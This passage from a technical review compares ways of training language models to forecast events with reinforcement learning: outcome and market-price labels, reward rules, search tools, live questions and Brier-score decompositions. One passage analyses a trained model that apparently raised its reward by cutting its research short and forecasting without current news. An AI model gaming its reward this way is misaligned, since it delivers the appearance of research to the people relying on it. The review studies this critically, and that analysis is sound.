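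Levy apparently changed approach as well, from training on market prices to training on real outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, a blog post whose author describes an Oxford thesis with the same method, reports that training on prices brought quick gains on high-volume markets but generalised poorly to other questions. The post suggests that popular markets attract so much commentary that a model learns to find someone else's forecast online. After the switch to outcomes, the gains were larger with DeepSeek V3.1. The model and its research tools also changed, and the test had only 100 questions, so it's unclear how much the new labels contributed.

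### Open-ended questions

Chandak and colleagues also argue that yes-or-no labels often reinforce bad reasoning, because a model that reasons wrongly still has a 50% chance of answering a binary question correctly. Someone with a mistaken theory of Ukrainian politics is much less likely to name the next prime minister correctly than to get a yes-or-no question right.

How much this helps depends on how often sound reasoning succeeds. Suppose sound reasoning gets 70% of binary questions right and unsound reasoning gets 50%. If each is tested on a separate set of questions, each set needs about 46 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the rates on open-ended questions are 20% and 2%, about 22 are enough. But if those questions are so hard that the rates are 5% and 1%, each set needs about 144. Open-ended questions therefore give a stronger signal only if the model can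 answer a reasonable share of them.

The reward for such questions comes from Damani and colleagues, who wanted models to give correct answers along with honest confidence. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, their reward is

z − (c − z)².

They prove that, for any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the answer's true chance of being right, and that among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. If that chance is p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The second property fails with the log score. An answer with an honestly stated 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

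Damani and colleagues tested the reward on questions with known answers. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The combined reward gave an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for rewarding correctness alone, and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On other kinds of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for rewarding correctness alone and 0.40 for the model before this training.

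Chandak and colleagues call this reward "Brier score", although it already includes credit for a correct answer. Their own reward adds a second z, an extra point for a correct answer, which made "Unknown" answers rare.

They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had always stated a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues' reward fixed the calibration but improved accuracy less. Adding the extra credit gave higher accuracy with about the same Brier-style score.

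### Binary and open-ended training compared

Chandak and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 20,000 questions: binary questions from Manifold, open-ended questions from Forbes articles, and an even mixture of the two. On the open-ended validation questions, where scores run from −1 to 1 and higher is better, the model scored −0.009 before this training. Training on binary questions raised the score to only 0.004, while the mixture raised it to 0.065 and open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. On binary Metaculus questions, training on binary questions or the mixture improved results, but training on open-ended questions alone did not.

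This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The Manifold questions went back five years, so many of the events happened before the knowledge cutoff and the model may have memorized the outcomes. The open-ended questions were newer and came from another source. Still, the result shows that training on one format may not carry over to the other.

The team therefore trained the final model, OpenForecaster-8B, on the OpenForesight questions plus 2,000 binary ones from Metaculus. They put the two kinds in separate batches, which they found crucial for good performance on binary questions. Training took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

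On 302 open-ended test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier-style score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but slightly less accurate than the other large models. On 449 binary Metaculus questions, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Its advantage was therefore strongest on open-ended questions, which made up most of its training.

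Training also made the model's forecasts more consistent with one another overall. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but its detailed table shows only 15% and 4%. The model did worse on one basic check, which is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening should add up to 1.

Ye and colleagues later applied the same training method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model behind AlphaBet. On FutureX, a test of upcoming events, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the scale from 0 to 2. On Forecast-Dojo, it worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, although the confidence intervals overlap. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on supplied articles did not prepare the model to search for itself. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training.

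### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Open-ended questions make lucky guesses rarer, but an outcome still doesn't show which step of the reasoning was wrong. Lee and colleagues propose rewarding models for reasoning that a judge model rates highly and for correct answers to related subquestions. For example, a model forecasting an election might also have to predict who will lead the October polls and whether two candidates will form an alliance. Someone who understands the election should do well on several of these questions, while a lucky guesser probably won't.

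Subquestions supply more outcomes, but these depend partly on the same events, so they add less information than the outcomes of independent questions. Lee and colleagues also suggest writing some subquestions in hindsight, based on the events that turned out to matter. That could leak the outcome. For example, the presence of a subquestion about an obscure alliance is evidence that the alliance became important.

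In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with rewards based on another model's judgment of its reasoning rather than on outcomes. Qwen researched each question in segments and summarized its evidence and current forecast after each one. GLM-5.2 scored each segment on its search, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. A segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, received −1 regardless of its other scores.

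The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket. The PPO and GRPO versions both used the judge's scores as the reward.

| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With summaries, untrained | – | 0.193 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then trained with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
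| Market price | – | 0.134 |

Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came before any reinforcement learning, but on ForecastBench, PPO added much more than the earlier steps. Without the summaries and the initial fine-tuning, using the judge's scores with PPO barely changed the ForecastBench score and made the Polymarket forecasts worse, while using them with GRPO improved both.

The Polymarket questions covered only six days, so small differences on them mean little. The main text reports no results from training the same model, with the same tools, on outcomes, so it is unclear whether the judge's scores were better labels than outcomes or merely useful ones.

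Chai and colleagues checked 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions for faulty reasoning and found that forecasts with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as those without. They take this as evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But it could also mean that the faults they looked for had little effect on the forecasts, in which case penalising them would do little good. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

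### When outcomes are enough

Outcomes alone are a good choice when a developer has several thousand largely independent questions and wants to correct errors that appear across many subjects. They don't require a market or a judge. The developer should still remove the division by the standard deviation and avoid memorisation before blaming noise for a failed run.

Market prices are more useful labels than outcomes when similar events are scarce or outcomes are years away, provided the market is actively traded. A developer can start with prices and switch to outcomes as they accumulate. If prices are consistently off by 0.05 for events with a true probability of 0.70, the average of about 84 similar outcomes is as accurate as the price. Developers need outcomes to train a model to beat the market and to test whether it does.

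Open-ended questions suit a model that must come up with possible answers itself, but the model also needs some training on yes-or-no questions if people will ask it those. Having a judge score the model's reasoning is most promising for long research tasks, where one outcome would otherwise be the only label for dozens of searches. Since a judge can reward reasoning that sounds careful but predicts badly, developers should choose between saved copies of the model by their scores on resolved questions.

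## What the model reads before it forecasts

For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, with several prediction dates per event. Every model made better forecasts when it could search a news archive and run calculations. GPT-5.5's Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.698 to 0.564. Without these tools, the average score across models stayed near 0.769 throughout an event's life. With them, it improved from 0.670 in the first third to 0.606 in the last.

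Developers can attach a fixed set of news headlines or summaries to each question, have other agents research the question before training starts, or let the model search for news itself during training. Only the last approach lets the model learn from outcomes how to search.

### News chosen in advance

Turtel and colleagues put the question and a fixed set of news items in each training prompt. Chandak and colleagues attach a random number of passages, from zero to five, to each OpenForesight question. Supplying fixed text takes little compute, and developers can check the text for leaks once and reuse it. The model also reads the same text in every rollout of a question, so differences in reward come from how it used the news, not from luck in finding it.

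For the same reason, no rollout can earn a better reward by finding information the others missed. *Do Your Own Research* notes that Turtel and colleagues blamed part of their models' remaining shortfall on outdated headlines. A model trained on supplied articles may also search poorly when it later has to find its own, as GLM-4.5-Air seems to have done.

### Research by other agents

Mantic's forecasting system, which Thinking Machines described in March 2026, works in two phases. Research agents first collect information about the question. For a question about whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, they look for reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and news about Venezuela's economy. A second model then receives a summary of their findings and makes the forecast. Mantic previously used general-purpose models for this phase,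 but has now trained a model for it.

The training set had about 10,000 questions, all about whether an event would happen before a given date. Mantic ran the research once for each question and stored the resulting prompt. It then trained GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier reward, using eight rollouts per question and not dividing by the standard deviation.

The model doesn't state a probability directly. It describes when the event might happen, as a weighted mixture of scenarios that each have their own distribution over time, and the probability for the question's deadline follows from that description. As a worked example, suppose the model gives a weight of 0.3 to a scenario in which the event takes 60 days on average, and 0.7 to one in which it takes 1,000 days. If the daily chance is constant within each scenario, the probability that the event happens within 90 days is

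0.3 × 0.777 + 0.7 × 0.086 = 0.293.

The same mixture gives a probability of 0.14 for a deadline in 30 days. Using one mixture for every deadline prevents the model from giving an earlier deadline a higher probability than a later one, which could happen if it estimated each probability separately.

Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The tournament uses a rescaled log score, on which a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous quarter, earns 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The 7.2-point gain equals about 0.05 in the average log score.

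A version trained without the research or the mixture tool gained only 3 points and never reached 38.6, the score of the untrained model that had both. *Do Your Own Research* concludes that research accounts for most of the gain from training. That may be right, but this version lacked both research and the mixture tool, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The trained model was also useful in combination with others. The best ensemble of five forecasts that Mantic found had one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 and two from the trained model, which therefore had 40% of the weight. The trained model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the leading models but had different errors, which made them valuable in an average. Only Grok 4 was harder to replace. The account doesn't mention using separate questions to choose the weights, so the 40% may partly reflect chance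 features of this tournament.

### Training on events from after the test

Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, so many of them concern events during or after the test quarter. Excluding the test questions from training prevents only exact repeats. A training question about whether two countries would sign a trade deal before July 2025 could teach the model the answer to a test question about their tariffs. A stored research summary written for a question in September 2025 may also include events from May, which the model may repeat in reasoning that training then reinforces.

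The overlap could also have the weaker effect of teaching the model general patterns from that quarter, such as whether governments carried out their threats more or less often than usual. The overlap could favour the trained model, because Mantic compared that model only with others whose knowledge cutoffs fell before the tournament began.

The version without research gained only 3 points in total, even though it could have memorised the same outcomes if it trained on the same questions. Memorised outcomes alone therefore probably don't explain the full gain of 7.2 points, though facts from the stored research could have added to it. Mantic considered testing on the autumn 2025 tournament but judged its questions to be lower quality. That tournament would also have overlapped with the training period. A clean test would need questions from 2026, or a model trained only on questions that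 resolved before April 2025.

### How AlphaBet learns to search

AlphaBet, from October 2026, makes searching part of training. Ye and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air three tools. The first searches for articles and returns the title, date and a short extract of each match, with five matches by default. The second returns up to 8,000 tokens of an article the model has found. The third runs short Python programs, for example to work out how often something has happened in the past. The model can use the tools up to 200 times before it has to give its probabilities.

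For each question and date, the model searches Forecast-Dojo's frozen archive in sixteen independent rollouts. The training update reinforces or discourages everything the model wrote, including its search queries, but not the text its tools returned.

Training on outcomes can improve the model's search queries. Suppose four rollouts answer the same yes-or-no question. Three miss an important article and answer 0.40, while the fourth finds it and answers 0.70, the probability the article supports. If the event happens, the fourth rollout's advantage is +0.20, and if it doesn't, the advantage is −0.25. Since the event has a 70% chance of happening, the average advantage is +0.07, and training gradually makes that kind of query more common. The signal is noisy, because a rollout that answered 0.70 without finding the article would receive the same reward.

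The model researches and forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves, and all the forecasts for an event are scored against the same outcome. Forecast-Dojo sets the number of dates to roughly the square root of the number of available days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 49 available days, for example, has seven prediction dates. Forecast-Dojo spreads the dates over the event's life, with a preference for days when the market moved or there was a lot of news.

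A forecast made six weeks before the outcome can be scored against the same 0 or 1 as one made the day before. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score on each date is the probability justified on that date. If that probability is 0.30 early on and 0.90 later, then across many similar events, about 30% of those in the early situation will happen and about 90% of those in the later one.

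### The information gap and the reporting gap

For yes-or-no questions, Ye and colleagues' division of avoidable error into an information gap and a reporting gap takes a simple form. If q is the probability supported by all the archived news, h the one supported by the articles the model found, and p the forecast, the average avoidable error under the Brier score is

average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)².

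The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap.

Suppose the articles a model reads leave two situations equally likely. The full archive supports a probability of 0.80 in the first and 0.40 in the second, so the articles alone support 0.60, but the model outputs 0.75. The information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.0625. This matches the average of the squared distances from 0.75 to 0.80 and to 0.40, which are 0.0025 and 0.1225. The gaps add up only as averages over both situations, since in the first one 0.75 is closer to 0.80 than 0.60 is.

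The formula assumes that no information from after the prediction date has leaked in. It shows only that a better average score reduces the sum of the two gaps, so one gap could grow while the other shrinks by more.

### Several dates or one

AlphaBet trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 events. For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a version on one date per event, divided evenly among early, middle and late dates. They also trained a version that wrote a notebook on each date and received it again on the next. The table gives multi-option Brier scores on later events from Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, another set of forecasting questions.

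| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo Brier | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |
| Several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on one date per event produced 0.063 of the improvement, and using several dates added another 0.042. On FutureX, the extra dates added only 0.012. Each row reports a single training run, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

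The extra dates provided no new outcomes. Both versions used the same number of rollouts per training step, so on average they trained on each event's outcome equally often. The single-date version used the same date for an event every time, while the other used some dates when news about the event was thin and others when it was plentiful. This variety may explain the improvement. The study doesn't test spending the same effort on 3,965 different events with one date each, which should teach the model more because each event would supply its own outcome.

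Training on several dates helped most for forecasts made long before an event closed. The benefit was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the close, 0.051 at 7 to 14 days, 0.035 at 3 to 7 days and 0.017 in the last three days. Early forecasts have more room to improve, but this probably explains only part of the pattern. In the Forecast-Dojo tests, the average score of the 12 models was only about a tenth worse early in an event than late, whereas the benefit of training on several dates was about four times as large for the earliest forecasts as for the latest.

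### Notes carried between dates

The notebook was meant to let the model revise its earlier view instead of starting again. It didn't improve the forecasts, and it made each training step take about 2.3 times as long. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forecasts didn't improve because of how the reward works. Each date's reward applies only to what the model wrote on that date, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that helps a forecast two weeks later. The only direct reward for the notebook is for having the right format and agreeing with the current forecast.

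Untrained models had mixed results with notebooks too. Of the 12 models in Forecast-Dojo, six had better Brier scores with a notebook and six had worse ones. The notebook had a clearer benefit in lowering costs. It reduced the cost per forecast by a median of 24% among the five proprietary models, and from $5.85 to $3.90 for GPT-5.5. Most of the saving came on later dates, when the models could reuse earlier findings.

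Notes can help more within a single research session. In Chai and colleagues' study, the model periodically replaced its earlier research with a summary, which improved its Polymarket forecasts even before any training. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote summaries more often, with fewer tool calls between them. Unlike AlphaBet's notebook, these summaries were scored directly, including on whether they preserved conflicting evidence.

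### Swapping the evidence and the reader

Ye and colleagues tested whether AlphaBet had learned to search better or to forecast better from what it found. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had retrieved, then had four models forecast from each collection without tools or access to the original search queries, reasoning or calculations. The table gives the four models' Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

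| Reader | No articles | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did better with AlphaBet's articles, by a statistically significant 0.011 to 0.016. Two of the readers were models from other companies, so the articles were more useful in general, not just to AlphaBet. Changing the reader made a larger difference. With the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by 0.058 to 0.060. It also led by 0.035 with no articles, so more than half of that advantage didn't depend on the news.

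By these figures, about a fifth of the improvement came from better retrieval. Training had less to add there because the untrained model already searched well. The articles it found improved the readers' scores by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with no articles.

In the swap experiment, AlphaBet with its own articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained model with its own, compared with 0.105 better in the ordinary test. AlphaBet scored almost the same in both, but the untrained model scored 0.702 in the swap experiment, where it was given a clean set of articles, and 0.731 in the ordinary test, where it did its own research. One reason may be that the ordinary test gave unusable answers the worst possible score, whereas the swap experiment treated them as uniform guesses. The untrained model may also have been worse at drawing a conclusion at the end of a long search.

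AlphaBet scored 0.642 when it read the articles the untrained model had found, close to its best result. This suggests that training on research saved in advance, as Mantic did, could capture most of the benefit at a lower cost. But AlphaBet learned to read while also learning to search, and Ye and colleagues did not train a version on the same events with saved research. Their only model trained on fixed articles learned from different, open-ended questions, so its weak result doesn't settle whether saved research would be enough.

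### Searching less after training

*Do Your Own Research*, also from October 2026, used 2,113 Polymarket questions, each with one prediction date, to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to search. The model could make up to three web searches per question, and a filter removed pages with information from after the prediction date. Training reduced the average number of attempted searches from 3.8 to 2.25 and raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly 100%. The paper interprets the drop in searches as discipline, because the trained model less often repeated searches that had returned nothing useful.

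One of the paper's examples suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that a model can improve its reward by stopping its research sooner if its tools often return little. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter rejected both pages the model tried to read, and one search returned a single article from August 2024. The model reasoned partly as if the 2024 election had not happened yet. It answered 0.20 and scored well when no meeting took place, although it had found no current news.

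The scores don't show that the model learned to search well either. On 265 test questions, its binary Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 for always answering 0.50. The questions were hard because the study had removed those on which the market was already confident. Calibration improved by 31%, but this didn't require better research, since it improved by 39% in a run without search.

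The number of searches is a poor guide to their quality. Across the 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested for Forecast-Dojo, the number of searches correlated only weakly (0.31) with how much a model's forecasts improved over an event's life. The amount of newly dated evidence that the model recorded in its notebook correlated much more strongly (0.74). When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on a larger one's research, its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749.

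### Learning from live questions

AlphaBet and *Do Your Own Research* use past events, so they depend on accurate dates and filters. *FutureWorld*, from April 2026, avoids that dependence by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Every evening at eight, the system selects 500 yes-or-no questions due to resolve the next day from about 2,000 candidates collected from 72 websites. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. The model has to search the web at least once before it answers, and the system stores four rollouts per question. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model.

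The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration all improved, and most subject areas benefited. The models also did better on a separate set of daily questions that included multiple-choice and numerical ones, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions.

On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. At that rate, about 710 of each day's 2,000 rollouts were wasted, and eight days of training produced roughly 2,600 usable outcomes. Some answers were missing because websites were slow to publish them, and a second attempt a day later would have recovered some of these. The team waits an extra day in its own benchmark. Other answers were missing because the event had been postponed or cancelled. If the system drops such questions, the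 model gets little practice at predicting that a planned event won't take place.

The larger drawback of live training is that it is limited to next-day questions. If questions took a month to resolve, the first reward would arrive after a month, and each update would apply to answers written by a month-old copy of the model. Replaying old events removes the wait. AlphaBet's training dates covered seven months, but a run of 120 training steps took about 62 hours, and the team could repeat it with different settings on the same events. A live run can't be repeated because the web will have changed and the outcomes will be known. Developers could train on replayed events first and then use live questions to keep the model current, but none of these studies tests the combination.

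FutureWorld asks about events that haven't happened yet, so its searches can't find the outcomes, but they can find prediction-market prices. In *Do Your Own Research*, models that could see the market price had Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.215 on the test questions, close to the market's own 0.189. Without the price, the scores of leading models worsened by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any effect of training in that study. Some of FutureWorld's improvement could therefore come from learning to look up the odds, which wouldn't help with questions that have no market.

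## What the model has learned: base rates, calibration or better judgement

A model can lower its Brier score in three ways. It can learn that most questions resolve no and lower all its forecasts. It can learn that events it forecasts at 90% happen only 75% of the time, and adjust its numbers. Or it can get better at telling which events will happen. Someone who already knows the base rate and can correct the numbers with a formula needs training only for the third.

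### Comparing the model with a constant

If a share b of questions resolves yes, always forecasting b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b). In the five-rule experiment, b was 28.5%, which gives a score of 0.204. The untrained model beat this by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so both models' forecasts contained information beyond the base rate. This comparison doesn't show why the lead grew, because a model that already ranks questions fairly well can improve its score simply by lowering forecasts that are too high.

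The test can also start from a model's Brier score and work back to a base rate. For any score below 0.25, there is a share of yes outcomes below one half at which always forecasting that share would score the same as the model. If the actual share is lower, the constant forecast beats the model. The table gives this break-even share for two earlier studies.

| Test set | Brier score, untrained and trained | Break-even share, untrained and trained |
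|---|---|---|
| Polymarket study, modified GRPO | 0.215, 0.192 | 31%, 26% |
| Future-as-Label, Metaculus questions | 0.247, 0.179 | 45%, 23% |
| Future-as-Label, generated questions | 0.243, 0.198 | 42%, 27% |

The last row is a reason for caution about the size of the improvement. When Turtel and colleagues later used the same procedure to build the five-rule dataset, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. If the earlier generated questions were similar, the trained model scored only slightly better than a constant forecast, and most of its 0.045 gain came from reaching the constant's score. The Metaculus result is stronger because, at that platform's usual yes rate of about 30%, a constant forecast would score 0.21, much worse than the trained model's 0.179.

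Dai and colleagues tested several models on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. About 83% resolved no, so a constant forecast of 0.17 would get a Brier score of about 0.141. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.146 and OpenForecaster-8B scored 0.157, both worse than the constant. The Future-as-Label model scored 0.137, slightly better than the constant, but its accuracy was 82.9%, about the same as always answering no.

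This test was hard for the two outcome-trained models because they had learned to forecast from news, while the inputs Dai and colleagues describe contain only the question and its resolution criteria. The results are therefore a poor measure of how well the models interpret evidence.

Base rates also differ between kinds of question. Dai and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights to forecast from the question's text alone, using outcomes and human forecasts as labels. It scored 0.140, with an AUC-ROC of 0.650. Untrained Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, had an AUC-ROC of 0.633. A model can therefore improve its ranking by learning which kinds of event seldom happen, without following the news. This is a forecasting skill, which human forecasters use deliberately when they ask how often similar events have happened, but it is different from weighing this week's reports.

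### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to divide a Brier score into parts. Put all questions with the same forecast into one group. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the questions, with forecast fₖ and observed frequency oₖ, and let b be the overall base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum is *reliability*, the penalty for probabilities that don't match observed frequencies. The second is *resolution*, the credit for sorting questions into groups with different rates of yes outcomes. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the questions and equals the score from always forecasting the base rate.

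In the earlier worked example, a model forecasts 0.9 on 100 questions, of which 75 resolve yes, and 0.2 on another 100, of which 20 do. Uncertainty is 0.249, resolution is 0.076 and reliability is 0.011, which gives a Brier score of 0.185. If the model changes its 0.9 to 0.75, the reliability penalty disappears and the score falls to 0.174. If it then learns to divide those 100 questions into 50 with a 90% chance of yes and 50 with a 60% chance, and forecasts accordingly, resolution rises and the score falls to 0.163. Both steps improve the score by 0.011, but only the second requires the model to get better at separating more likely events from less likely ones.

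The published figures for the five-rule experiment allow a rough split of the improvement in Brier score between reliability and resolution. When forecasts are grouped, the reliability term is at least the square of the expected calibration error, and equals it if the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency is the same size in every group. On that assumption, Brier training reduced the reliability term from 0.012 to 0.003, which accounts for 0.009 of the total improvement of 0.021 and leaves 0.012 for resolution. Uneven gaps would change the split.

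### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues used a different decomposition, which Ville Satopää and others published in 2021. Satopää also co-wrote the five-rule paper. The decomposition assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity decides each event, and that the forecaster sees an imperfect version of it. *Information* is the part of what the forecaster sees that varies with the hidden quantity. *Noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome, and *bias* is a constant shift up or down. These parts don't correspond to Murphy's, because noise damages both calibration and ranking.

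The table gives each part's estimated contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

| Training reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias contributed most to the improvement under four of the rules and tied with information under Beta(8,8). The trained models also gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one. Both findings are consistent with the models having learned how often news questions resolve no. Under the Brier reward, information made up a bit more than a third of the estimated improvement. In the rough Murphy split, resolution made up nearly three-fifths, so the estimated share from better judgement depends a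 good deal on the method.

These are estimates from a fitted model, and their totals differ from the observed improvements by roughly one to two percentage points, which is more than several of the entries in the table. The noise contribution for Beta(2,8) changes sign when the forecast is the median of five answers. The contrast between the log and Brier rewards is more robust. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with three seeds, the Brier-trained models again had more information, and the log-trained models had less bias and noise.

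AUC-ROC measures how well forecasts rank the questions, regardless of calibration, and needs no fitted model. It rose from 0.7248 before training to 0.7511 after Brier training. The three repeat runs averaged 0.7395, so the typical gain is probably closer to 0.015. With 965 questions, a single AUC-ROC has a standard error of about 0.02, though comparing models on the same questions is more precise. All eleven trained models in the paper, including the repeats, ranked the questions better than the untrained model.

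The log-trained repeats also averaged 0.7395, which seems to contradict the finding that Brier training added more information. Noise can explain this, because it scrambles a ranking that the extra information would otherwise improve. Taking the median of several answers removes some of the noise. In the main experiment, this raised the Brier-trained model's AUC-ROC by 0.020 and the log-trained model's by 0.011.

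### The untrained model with a correction curve

A more direct test is to fit a correction curve to the untrained model's forecasts on resolved questions, then compare the corrected forecasts with the trained model's. If the two do equally well, training has improved the forecasts no more than the correction curve did.

Dai and colleagues came close to running this control. They fitted curves on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and applied them to their later test set. The best simple method was isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, so it can move probabilities by any amount but can't reverse the order of two forecasts. OpenForecaster-8B started as Qwen3-8B and the Future-as-Label model as Qwen3-32B.

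| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-8B, corrected | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.638 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.663 |
| OpenForecaster-8B, corrected | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-32B, corrected | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 |
| Future-as-Label | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 |
| Future-as-Label, corrected | 0.134 | 0.037 | 0.677 |

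Corrected Qwen3-8B beat OpenForecaster, and corrected Qwen3-32B tied with Future-as-Label. When both the trained and untrained models have a correction curve, training on outcomes improves the Brier score by only 0.002 or 0.003. Training also improved the ranking, which no curve could do. But averaging ten answers from the untrained model nearly matched that gain for Qwen3-8B (AUC-ROC 0.661) and exceeded it for Qwen3-32B (0.700).

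The comparison gives the curves one advantage, because Dai and colleagues fitted them on questions from the same two platforms as the test, while the trained models had learned mostly from questions generated from news. This matters because the same staircase did not help on a third platform, Kalshi. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, over half about finance, it worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.244 and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged at 0.258.

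Training on outcomes had mixed results on the Kalshi questions. OpenForecaster improved on its starting model, with a Brier score of 0.244 and a better AUC-ROC. Future-as-Label did worse than its starting model on both measures, and its Brier score of 0.258 was worse than always answering 0.50. Most models got about 60% of the questions right, which suggests a much more even mix of yes and no outcomes. A model or curve that had learned to give low probabilities of yes would do worse on such questions, and Future-as-Label and the Qwen3-32B staircase both did.

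None of this settles the question for forecasting from news. A clean control would fit the curve on the same outcomes used for training, give both models the same articles and test them on a new set of questions with a different base rate. Ye and colleagues' evidence swap does show one gain that no curve could reproduce, because other companies' models also forecast better from the articles AlphaBet had found. Mantic's ensemble result is weaker evidence, since the untrained model might also have made different errors from the other models in the ensemble.

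### Better probabilities inside the untrained model

A model may already have some of what looks like new judgement before it is trained to forecast, even if its stated probabilities don't reflect it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* investigates this with *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers trained probes on answers to OpenForesight questions to predict whether each answer would prove correct.

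For GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet's starting model, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did (AUC-ROC of 0.783 versus 0.691). The probe was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.102 versus 0.255. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was clearly better calibrated, but its advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones became uncertain once the researchers removed answers whose reasoning had already revealed the result.

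The result differed for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. Its stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did (0.758 and 0.756), although the probe was still better calibrated. One explanation is that training teaches a model to reflect in its stated confidence a distinction it could already make. However, this comparison is between different models, and a proper test would probe the same model before and after training.

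Better probabilities alone can't explain higher accuracy on open-ended questions, because the model has to name the right answer. After training on 20,000 such questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Chandak and colleagues' validation set rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, or about six more correct answers out of 207. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25 percentage points on the test set after training on OpenForesight, but it had no previous reinforcement learning, so part of that gain may come from learning to reason through questions at all.

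### Transfer to other tasks

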